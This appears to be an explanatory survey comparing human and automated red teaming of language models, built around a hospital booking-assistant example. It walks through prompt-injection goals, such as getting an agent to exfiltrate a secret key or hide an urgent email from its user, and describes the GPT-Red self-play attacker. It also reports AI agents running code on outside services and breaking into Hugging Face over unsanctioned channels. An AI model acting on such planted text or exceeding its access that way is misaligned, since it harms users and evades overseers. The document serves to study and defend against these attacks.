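# Human adversarial testing of AI systems and its place in AI assurance

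## What human adversarial testing is

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. Armies and computer-security teams used it first. AI developers now use it on language models (the programs behind chatbots) and on the products they build around them, before and after release. In human adversarial testing, people devise and carry out the attempts, with or without software to help. Automated red teaming instead uses a program, usually another AI model, to generate and refine them. Trained AI attackers now outperform people on some tasks, which raises the question of what human testers can still contribute.

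*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) places AI red teaming within the wider field of testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and says that it "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". According to the paper, the usual aim is coverage, meaning a view of every way a system could do harm.

### One assistant, five kinds of test

Suppose a hospital puts a chat assistant on its website. A language model reads what patients type, checks the booking system, and makes, moves or cancels appointments. It also reads referral letters that patients upload. The hospital wants it to stick to scheduling, keep other patients' details private, and direct anyone who describes an emergency to the emergency services.

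| Method | What testers look for in the assistant | What they come away with |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How many of 1,000 fixed booking requests it completes correctly | A score to compare with other assistants |
| Ordinary user testing | Whether patients can book without getting stuck | Confusions and complaints from people who want it to work |
| Penetration test | Whether an intruder can reach the booking database, for instance with a stolen staff password | Exploitable holes, their impact, and repairs |
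| Audit | Whether records, permissions and procedures meet a stated standard | A finding of compliance or non-compliance |
| Red teaming | Whether a hostile, careless or desperate user can bring it to leak, mislead or harm | Examples of failure and how the testers produced them |

A red teamer whose approach fails can look at the system's answer and try something else, whereas a benchmark's questions are fixed in advance. An attack revised this way to suit a particular system and its defences is called an adaptive attack. User testing also involves live people, but they are trying to do something else, such as get an appointment, so they will find a privacy leak only by accident. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats an older warning from computer security that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one risk hearing less about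 possible vulnerabilities.

Of the related practices, penetration testing is the hardest to distinguish from human adversarial testing. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) assigns exploitability, impact and repair to penetration testing, and harmful output, unsafe behaviour and misuse to AI red teaming, but argues for combining the two. Under its rule, a red-team scenario becomes a penetration-test finding once the tester has shown a feasible attack path and linked the resulting behaviour to a breach of the system's intended purpose. Getting the assistant to cancel a stranger's scan would meet this standard, but getting it to write an offensive poem would not.

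### The working vocabulary

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to give help that its developer meant it to refuse. A patient who talks the assistant into recommending a drug dose has jailbroken it. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material that the model reads, such as an email, a web page or the uploaded referral letter, and the text diverts the model from its user's task. The user may be entirely innocent. Usage of "prompt injection" varies. The 2025 attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the OECD summarises, lists both direct and indirect prompt injection. The network company Cisco describes the direct kind as an adversary's own input and the indirect kind as input that arrives through a third-party channel, a description that fits the doctored letter.

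Testers also need a threat model, a statement of who might attack or be harmed, what access they have and what they want. One threat model for the assistant describes a patient with an ordinary login who wants medical advice. Another describes an estranged relative who wants to know when someone will be at the clinic. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a threat model for jailbreaks with three components: criteria for whether a response to a request is a success, a probability distribution over the harmful requests of interest, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information.

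The attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which an attack works. A scenario is one fixed test situation with a task, a point of attack and a definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates usually count goals met, regardless of how many tries were made at each. One study reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own jailbreak method and 31 percent for a rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the higher figure was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the lower one on a single response. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A request that works one time in a hundred therefore has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

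*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes automated red teaming as typically having three parts: an attack model, a target, and a judge model. The attack model writes an attempt, the target responds, and the judge scores the response. In many designs, the attack model then uses the score to revise its attempt and tries again. An automated judge is any model or program that decides whether an output counts as a failure.

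### From war games to language models

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that they date to the Prussian army of 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations for the government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red team units, partly to guard against groupthink.

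Computer security had adopted the idea by then. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. The practice later spread to language models. A 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues examined six public exercises, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. One exercise produced a public dataset of 38,961 attacks. Another, held at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, was the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time. The research literature has since shifted towards automation. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) collects 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 manual.

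The term "AI red-teaming" entered US policy in October 2023, when President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under that definition, the testing often takes place in controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The flaws could be discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations or risks of misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed that this is broader than the usual security meaning, since the testing need not concern security or involve an adversarial attack. A hospital clerk testing a system with a checklist of awkward questions would qualify. Feffer and colleagues objected that the definition left open which risks to look for, who besides the developers should take part, how to report findings, and whether red teaming is enough on its own.

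President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its wording stayed in use, and that July Majumdar and colleagues offered nearly the same phrase as a working definition. A later order sets a voluntary period for government testing of models before release, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*.

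### What "human-centric" can mean, and four human roles

"Human-centric" red teaming can mean that people do the testing, that the tests look for harm to people, or that people decide what counts as failure. An exercise can have any one of these properties without the others. In the 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues, one language model wrote the attacks and another judged the results, but the harms under test (to autonomy, to the body, to the mind) came from a human-centred taxonomy. A contractor who spends a week trying to copy the source code of the hospital's supplier is a human tester, but is testing for harm to a company. Clinicians who read the transcripts of an overnight automated run and mark the dangerous ones decide what counts as failure without attacking anything themselves.

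A person can play four roles in adversarial testing: attacker, designer of the test, judge of harm, and accountable decision-maker. The claim that human testers are essential means something different for each role, and people often cite evidence for one version of the claim as evidence for another.

The claim about attackers is that people find attacks that programs miss. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) repeats a strong form of it, saying that automated pipelines have limited creativity and coverage, "making human input indispensable". This line comes from a literature review, and the paper makes no comparison of its own to support it. Better attack programs could also overturn this claim more easily than the other three. Testing it means giving people and programs the same system and goals and a comparable budget, and seeing what each side finds.

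The designer of a test chooses what to attack, whom to imagine attacking it, which harms to look for and what instructions to give. The claim is that a program cannot make these choices unaided. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports one practitioner's view that automated tools need human experts for the "cold-start", when a domain has no data, experience or template to work from. How much they need them probably depends on how local the knowledge is. A recent model will have been trained on plenty of text about triage, but on nothing about a waiting list shared by two clinics at a particular hospital.

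Feffer and colleagues measured the designer's influence. They kept the attack model, the method and the judge fixed and ran 22,500 attacks on five target models, using 45 versions of the instructions. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, not much less than the factor of about 1.31 for changing the target model. Attacks succeeded in 21.7 percent of attempts when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't, but this is only a correlation, because the examples came bundled with particular templates. They conclude that automation does not remove humans from the loop, since humans write the instructions. But in the experiment, a language model produced all 45 versions by revising five templates that people had written. The results are therefore good evidence that design matters, but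 much weaker evidence that a person has to do the designing.

The case for a human judge of harm, that only people can settle whether an output is a failure, is stronger for setting the criterion than for applying it. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge a study actually uses, human or automated, from the true criterion that judge stands in for. When a policy applies, they liken the true criterion to an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks it. Suppose the assistant offers a man with chest pain the next free slot, on Thursday. An automated judge can apply the hospital's emergency rule to thousands of such replies, but a person still has to write the rule and decide whether it covers a patient who mentions "a bit of tightness".

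The accountable decision-maker receives the findings, decides whether to release, delay or repair the system, and answers for the result. This person need not take part in the attacking, designing or judging. Feffer and colleagues want organisers to settle, among other things, how much risk is acceptable, who is in charge of the fix, and what accountability mechanisms exist. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) divides the duties between the host organisation and the red team, which may consist of third-party testers (people the developer does not employ). The host sets the scope, gives good-faith testers legal protection and permits publication after a grace period. The red team keeps to the agreed scope and responsibly discloses what it finds.

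Skill at finding flaws is irrelevant to this last role. Even if a program found every flaw in the assistant, the hospital's managers would still have to decide whether patients should use it. They might then have to defend that decision to others, which is what assurance is for. They could do so with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it.

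### A hunt for flaws or an examination of the whole system

The scope of the designer's role depends on the purpose of red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a critical thinking exercise to challenge the assumptions of a plan before it went ahead, and that work on generative AI has narrowed it to a search for flaws in existing models. They want to restore the broader practice at two levels. Micro-level red teaming probes the model, while macro-level red teaming follows the system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

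At the hospital, macro-level work would begin before the assistant existed, by asking whether booking needs AI, who would lose out if the phone line closed, and what the system must never be able to do. It would end by asking what happens to the stored conversations once the hospital switches the assistant off. Testers are unlikely to uncover these issues by typing hostile messages into a chat window.

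Majumdar and colleagues make a historical and conceptual argument and do not count how many exercises test only the model. Sinha and colleagues come closer to a count, using papers that an earlier systematic review had collected. All 99 papers on AI red teams described an attack on an AI component, and none described pre-engagement planning, scanning, vulnerability analysis or conventional cyber exploitation. None of the 69 papers on computer-security red teams described exploiting an AI component. Published papers are a poor guide to what companies do in private, but these papers support the complaint that exercises are too narrow.

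*From Firewalls to Frontiers* proposes a different remedy. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of computer-security red teaming and should adopt its practices: explicit threat models, rules of engagement that both sides agree in advance, procedures for disclosing flaws, and well-maintained tools. Their central reason is that attackers do not care which part of a system is AI. The estranged relative who fails to get past the assistant will try the password-reset page. They also report the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from other software and that security's structure would stifle a fast-changing field. Holders of that view want separate disclosure centres and separate bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities do not differ in kind even if the systems do, and that individually safe components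 can combine into an unsafe system.

This reply works well for harms involving an attacker. It works less well for the man with chest pain, because he has no adversary and security threat modelling starts from a hostile actor's goals and resources. Sinha and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They acknowledge that security teams have mostly dealt with harm to organisations, and they would bring in psychologists or sociologists when psychological and social harms are in scope. Majumdar and colleagues go further and reject the idea that red teaming is strictly adversarial. They want the team to ask what the builders did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real use. Like Sinha and colleagues, they want AI teams to learn from security, but they warn that its methods may not carry over to systems whose behaviour is probabilistic and closely tied to the people around them.

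## Do people find attacks that automated attackers miss?

Published success rates for human and automated attackers usually come from different tasks. Feffer and colleagues compared the instructions from earlier exercises and found that human testers mostly attack chatbots through an ordinary chat window, following long instructions that draw on their specialist knowledge. Automated attackers usually get a general description of harm and attack a wider range of systems through programming interfaces.

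*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through, but adaptive attacks got through most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The attack methods included a contest for people and an evolutionary search, a program that builds new attacks out of the more promising earlier ones. The researchers gave the people and the program the same targets and goals.

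More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They attacked AI agents that handle messages, travel plans and office files in a benchmark called AgentDojo. Contestants typed a text, which the software planted in something the agent would read, and watched what the agent did before trying again. The automated search attacked the same benchmark. One language model read a selection of past attempts and wrote eight new ones, another scored the results from 1 to 10, and the program kept a varied stock of the best for the next round. The search could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario.

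The contest and the search shared 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69 percent). Nasr and colleagues concluded that attacks from human experts "remain a valuable complement to automated attacks".

Individual contestants did less well. Only three tried all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75 percent of them, compared with 69 percent for the automated search, and the other two did worse than the search. The gap between 75 and 69 percent is only about two scenarios, which is very little evidence of a real difference.

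The contestants and the automated search also worked under different conditions. Contestants did not know that a defence might be in place, whereas the search received the filter's confidence score after each try when it faced a filter. But contestants could choose where to spend their effort, and the search had only one run at each scenario. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the result would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts.

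### A crowd against a single run

The 100 percent figure is for all the contestants combined. Suppose 100 people each have a 5 percent chance of breaking a scenario, independently of one another. By the formula for repeated tries, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 percent. The group would therefore outperform a program that succeeds 69 percent of the time, even though each person is far less likely to succeed than the program.

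In the contest, the success rate of submissions against one of the defences, MELON, ranged from roughly zero to 2.4 percent depending on the underlying model, but the contestants still broke every challenge.

A program can also have more tries. The search involves chance, so results can differ between runs on the same scenario, and Nasr and colleagues saw high variance. They expect several independent runs to do much better than one. Since progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, fresh starts would probably help more than longer runs.

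How much they would help depends on why the search failed in nine scenarios. The table shows three possible explanations, each of which gives an expected 20 successes out of 29 on a single run.

| Assumption about the 29 scenarios | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario gives each run a 69% chance | 69% | 90% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 15 always fall; 14 fall 36% of the time | 69% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
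| 20 always fall; 9 never do | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |

One run per scenario is not enough to determine whether the search failed in the nine scenarios because of bad luck or because they needed an idea it could not produce. If it was bad luck, three runs would nearly close the gap with the crowd. Otherwise, no number of runs would close it.

For people too, putting the attackers' average chance of success into the formula overstates their joint score when scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose each person has a 10 percent chance in half of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average is still 5 percent, but 100 people together break only half of the scenarios.

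Differences in skill have the opposite effect, making the formula's prediction too low. If one expert always succeeds and 99 other people never do, the average success rate is 1 percent. The formula then predicts a joint score of 63 percent, when the true figure is 100. Contestants' attempts are also unlikely to be independent, since many contestants will have read about the same tricks, and a hundred people repeating one failed idea have in effect made one attempt.

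Pooling attackers' results is still the right measure for some purposes. A company that puts an agent on the internet faces many attackers, and one successful attack is enough to hurt it. But those attackers can also run automated attacks repeatedly, so the company would need to know both what many people can do and what many automated runs can do.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) shows that an automated attacker can succeed much more often when given more tries. In tests on customer-management software, its attacker succeeded about 37 percent of the time on the first iteration, over 85 percent within three, and nearly always after ten. If each try had an independent 37 percent chance, the attacker would succeed within three tries only 75 percent of the time, so it seems to have learned from its failures. This result covers one domain on the developers' own platform and includes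 no human attackers.

### People with scripts and people without

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, April 2025) reported what looks like the opposite result. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for manual ones. The data came from Crucible, a free platform where users attack protected language models, for instance to extract a hidden string. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges.

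The two percentages are the share of user-challenge pairs in which the user solved the challenge at least once. Only about 2 percent of individual attempts worked.

In this study, "automated" means that a person used scripts. Users ran scripts in 347 user-challenge pairs, and in 187 of these they also attacked by hand. They succeeded in 76.9 percent of cases when they used scripts alone and in 63.1 percent when they combined scripts with manual work. The study therefore mostly compares human adversarial testing with and without software, and it provides little evidence about programs that work alone.

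Users also chose whether to write a script, and those who did were probably more skilled, more persistent, or both. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged 8. The classification adds to the problem. Mulla and colleagues initially labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and sessions of more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who typed five prompts and stopped would have counted as a manual failure.

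Mulla and colleagues also point out that scripts turn up more often on hard challenges, because people don't write scripts for puzzles they can solve by hand in five minutes. Manual users had the higher success rate on 5 of the 30 challenges. Nobody succeeded by hand on the two challenges where scripts were most common. Some of these comparisons rest on one or two automated successes.

Dreadnode, the company behind both the platform and the study, builds software for AI red teaming, so the finding suits its business. Its advice is moderate, though. It says people should devise promising lines of attack and then use programs to work through the variations. The data fit that advice reasonably well, although the mixed approach did worse than scripts alone.

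*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (May 2026) cites these figures to support handing red teaming to an AI agent while a human operator sets the direction, but the figures are not enough to support that conclusion. The paper's more relevant evidence comes from AIRTBench, a benchmark of 70 challenges for AI attackers working on their own. Leading models solved up to 61 percent of the challenges and, on difficult tasks, were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators. This is a strong argument for automation on grounds of efficiency, but it doesn't show whether people would have solved the challenges that the models failed.

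### The human lead in 2024

A year before the contest, people appeared to have a larger lead over automated attackers. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, from the GPT-4 era, described automated attackers as often repeating known strategies or producing novel attacks that did not work.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences built on a small open model against experienced red teamers. The testers tried to get help with 240 harmful requests, and each had up to 30 minutes of conversation per request. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started again from scratch, and a third could step in if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. An automated judge made the last check.

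Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked. People's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than this combined rate on the three defences that both people and the automated attacks targeted. On the fourth defence, CYGNET, people succeeded with 70.4 percent of requests. Its developers had reported a success rate of zero for automated attacks, but in a different set-up.

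However, the programs had to succeed with a single message, while people could hold a conversation, and more than 91 percent of people's successful attacks on the 240 requests took more than one turn. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution in comparing the rates. They left out Crescendo, an existing method close to their own conversational set-up, because its code was not yet available. Two of the six programs did have an advantage over people, because they could read the model's internal workings. The study is good evidence that conversation works better than one-shot attacks, but weaker evidence that people are better attackers than programs.

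One result is harder to explain by the rules. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than a rival defence, but people broke it more often than the rival. A buyer who compared the two using only automated attacks would have chosen the one that was weaker against people.

The testers struggled more with biology. Li and colleagues asked them to recover dangerous knowledge from a model whose developers had tried to remove it. The testers had no technical background in biology and found the 30-minute limit too short, so the researchers lifted it. The testers still beat the combined automated attacks by 25.6 points, but their success rate was lower than on the other requests. The researchers suspect that this kind of attack needs people who know the field.

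### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest held in late 2025, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. OpenAI later used the contest to test its automated attacker.

In each scenario, an AI agent was partway through a task for a user, and the contestant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code file. To succeed, the contestant had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hide from the user in its final reply that anything had gone wrong. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check for urgent emails, and the contestant had to make it mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its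 summary.

Contestants could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much. But contestants could plant only one text per attack and could not follow up after the agent replied.

The share of attempts that worked ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But contestants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 percent, and Gemini in all 37. An automated attacker can therefore look better or worse than people depending on which of these figures it is compared with.

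Success was also concentrated among a few contestants. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across scenarios with only small changes. Four contestants each produced an entire family, and the largest family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who hires a few testers may easily miss the people who come up with such attacks.

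### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model trained to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain the training method, which they call self-play. The attacker and a group of defender models train together, so that each side's progress makes the other side's task harder. One round goes as follows:

1. The training software picks a task, with a conversation and files, and a defender model to carry it out.
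2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the output of one tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside address. It also shows the attacker some context, typically the user's latest message.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
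4. The software checks that the attack obeys the rules. An attack that tampers with something a real outsider could not reach earns nothing.
5. The software inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting and for finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, adjusts both models so that whatever earned a reward becomes more likely.

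The equivalent for the hospital's booking assistant would be an attacker that controls one paragraph of a referral letter and rewrites it thousands of times while the assistant keeps getting better at ignoring it.

In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attack. Training against several models with different strengths made it search for each model's weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, the attacks it found against one did not always work on the other eight. Later versions of the attacker were better at breaking almost every earlier defender, so it was not simply forgetting old skills as it learned new ones.

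OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, then its best model, and used about as much computing power as in the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent commercial models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest safety training run ever documented.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that, on a replica of the Arena with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and human red teamers in 13 percent. GPT-Red had not been trained on these scenarios or goals.

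### What 84 against 13 percent compares

It is unclear what the 13 percent measures. It can't be the Arena's success rate per attempt, because no model there had a rate above 8.5 percent. It also doesn't seem to be the share of scenarios in which at least one person broke the model. Dziemian and colleagues collected successful attacks from the contest, with at most nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario. The collection includes 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, so contestants must have broken that model in at least 13 scenarios. That is at least 35 percent of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, and a larger share if GPT-5.1, which joined only for the second wave, did not face all of them.

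Wallace and colleagues refer to an average success rate and say that they took the scenarios from a dataset of human attacks, so the 13 percent may be the share of those recorded attacks that work on GPT-5.1. If so, they compared a typical human attack with the attack that GPT-Red selected after practising. Nasr and colleagues made nearly the reverse comparison, crediting people with the best result of a whole crowd. OpenAI's replica may also differ from the original contest, so the 35 percent is only a rough guide. But it suggests that the human score would have been a good deal higher than 13 percent if OpenAI had pooled the contestants.

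GPT-Red outperformed people partly because it could test drafts against the target. Wallace and colleagues also tested ordinary GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's special training. It did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without querying the target, and much better when it could try out drafts. GPT-Red did better still.

The Arena's contestants could also revise their attacks after seeing the target's response, but they were less persistent than a program and, in the case of GPT-5.1, short of time. GPT-5.1 was the only one of the 13 models to receive too few attempts to reach the range, between 4,000 and 9,000, where success against several other models began to climb faster. Still, people did poorly in this part of the comparison, because an off-the-shelf model with no access to the target matched their average.

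The choice of target also helped GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 was several versions old by July 2026, and GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's own models up to GPT-5.5. The contestants had encountered many models from different companies, including GPT-5.1 under a false name.

The comparison also used fixed scenarios, which set in advance what the agent was doing, where the attacker could write, and what would count as success. In SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, described it as "very, very good at finding exactly what will work", which is the skill that fixed scenarios measure. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that their result does not make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would not.

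GPT-Red has had some success outside fixed scenarios. OpenAI set it against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order an expensive item and offer it at that price, and cancel another customer's order. Here too, people had chosen the three goals, and nobody reported how human attackers would have done.

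### Which version of the claim survives

The broad claim that people are better attackers than programs no longer holds for single planted texts in fixed scenarios. A fairly simple search had already beaten two of the three contestants with a full record in 2025. GPT-Red's real margin over people may be smaller than the headline figures suggest, but the published comparison contains no evidence that people did better.

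A program can have a higher success rate than people and still miss attacks that they find. If a program breaks 84 of 100 scenarios and people break 13, together they break anywhere from 84, if the program also broke all 13, to 97, if it broke none of them. OpenAI's announcement gives only the two success rates, which are compatible with either extreme. In the 2025 contest, people broke all nine of the scenarios that the search missed.

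The case for human attackers is stronger in conversation, where they did best in 2024. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, attacks that use images, and jailbreaks. SiliconANGLE reports that it is weak at conversational attacks and limited with images, and that OpenAI will keep using human testers for both. The Arena allowed only one planted text per attack, so the 84 percent result does not cover conversational attacks. People may not keep this advantage, because GPT-Red's training already includes some conversational tasks and OpenAI plans to add more.

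A more durable argument comes from how OpenAI uses GPT-Red. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, after which GPT-Red succeeded less than 4 percent of the time on the replica of the Arena. That is a real improvement, but a model should be good at resisting an attacker it has trained against. The training gave GPT-5.6 no practice against any kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

Wallace and colleagues took some precautions against this. They held back GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some whole types of task for testing, and GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89 percent of these attacks. They also replayed the Arena's human attacks against GPT-5.6. None worked, but those attacks were old and had been written for other models. Nasr and colleagues found with their 12 defences that resistance to a fixed set of known attacks can collapse when the attacker adapts. A stronger test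 would be to have people develop new attacks against GPT-5.6 and to report which successful ones GPT-Red had missed.

Evidence is mixed on whether people are more original than automated attackers. Nasr and colleagues noticed nothing in their automated search's output that was not already in the literature or on the internet. But OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning.

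Contestants in the Arena were using the same idea in late 2025. It appeared in nearly 14,000 of their attempts and had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. The contestants' versions worked 4.3 percent of the time across all the models, whereas GPT-Red's worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1, though in a different kind of test. People and GPT-Red seem to have reached the idea separately, though it is unclear who had it first, and GPT-Red was probably much better at refining it. Fixed scenarios cannot show whether people are better at noticing kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test for.

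A varied group of people can find attacks that a particular program misses. This is most likely when the program has had little training or the developer has already used it to harden the target. For the hospital, this would mean leaving the doctored referral letters to a program and paying people to spend an afternoon talking to the assistant as an anxious parent or a relative who wants to know when someone will be at the clinic.

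## Finding kinds of failure that nobody specified

A tester can find a new way to cause a harm that is already on the test plan's list, or a harm that nobody put on the list. Suppose the hospital's test plan prohibits the assistant from revealing one patient's appointments to another. A tester who uses a new trick to make it reveal one has found a new route to a specified failure. Another tester asks the assistant to cancel an appointment and receives a confirmation, but then happens to check the booking system and sees that the appointment is still there. If the plan didn't cover false confirmations, this tester has found an unspecified failure.

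Whether a failure is specified depends on the plan, not on how strange the failure is. Another hospital might list false confirmations first. The contests and the tests of GPT-Red on fixed scenarios covered only specified failures, because the organisers had set the goals in advance.

One argument for keeping human testers rests on unspecified failures. It runs as follows:

1. An automated attacker pursues an objective.
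2. A person wrote that objective.
3. The attacker earns nothing for harms outside the objective, so it will not find them.
4. Finding them therefore takes someone who is free to change the question, and that has to be a person.

An automated attacker's objective can be as narrow as getting an agent to send one secret key to one address, or as wide as finding anything the hospital would regret. The argument gets weaker as the objective gets wider.

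People usually write the objective, though sometimes only in outline. Anthropic puts its new models through an automated audit, in which one model investigates another. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, each new model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenario descriptions written by people. No person decides how a session unfolds from there. The investigating model plays the user, makes up the results of any tools, and can rewind a conversation to try something else. A separate judge model then scores the target on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour.

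The third premise is wrong as it stands, because a program can run into a failure that it isn't rewarded for finding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. AISI gave the model a range of hacking tasks to measure its skill. On one task, which was impossible, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. An automated run can therefore produce a failure that nobody specified, but the failure stays in a log until a person or another program recognises it as one.

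The last step equates being human with being free to change the question. Contestants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena were human, but each had to cause one particular harmful action. Freedom to change the question is also not enough to ensure that testers find unspecified kinds of failure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated during a test over channels they were not meant to use and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the incident to four behaviours: writing files to shared infrastructure, asking other agents for help, passing on security holes, and using those holes to reach outside systems. Standard alignment tests did not measure most of these, and safety researchers had not flagged them as especially concerning, although they had been free to ask whatever they liked.

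### How the wording of a test changes its results

If people write the objectives, how they write them should affect what automated attackers achieve. Feffer and colleagues measured this in their experiment with 45 sets of instructions. They began by identifying 13 ways in which instructions vary across the 228 earlier exercises and methods. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some didn't define what counts as harmful, while others included criteria for each category of harm.

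The five templates behind those sets came from exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and AISI. Each template had versions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 sets in all. For physical harm, the broad version named only "physical harm", the intermediate version named loss of life, and the specific version added instructions for making one particular poison. The attack model wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them. Of the 22,500 attempts on the five target models, 20,812 produced a usable response. A judge model scored each of these responses out of ten, and six or more counted as a success.

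The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed instructions made attacks less successful for two of the three harms. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a notorious danger, such as a poison, makes a well-guarded model refuse, and that a narrow target leaves the attacker less to explore. The most specific instructions worked best only for psychological harm.

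Attack success also varied with the length of the instructions, at 18.0 percent for short ones, 14.9 percent for medium and 19.2 percent for long, although short instructions did better than long ones once the analysis controlled for the template, the harm and the target. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded less often than those that did not (15.1 against 18.7 percent), whereas instructions with worked examples did better than those without. An example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition may make it more likely to refuse. Like the result for examples, these differences are only correlations, because definitions also came with particular templates and the researchers measured length only afterwards.

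The same patterns appeared when a stronger commercial model was used as the attacker, and when it was used as a target. But the effects are modest. By one standard measure, the four properties of the instructions explain about 6 percent of the variation in results. Adding the template, the harm and the target model raises this to about 10 percent, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

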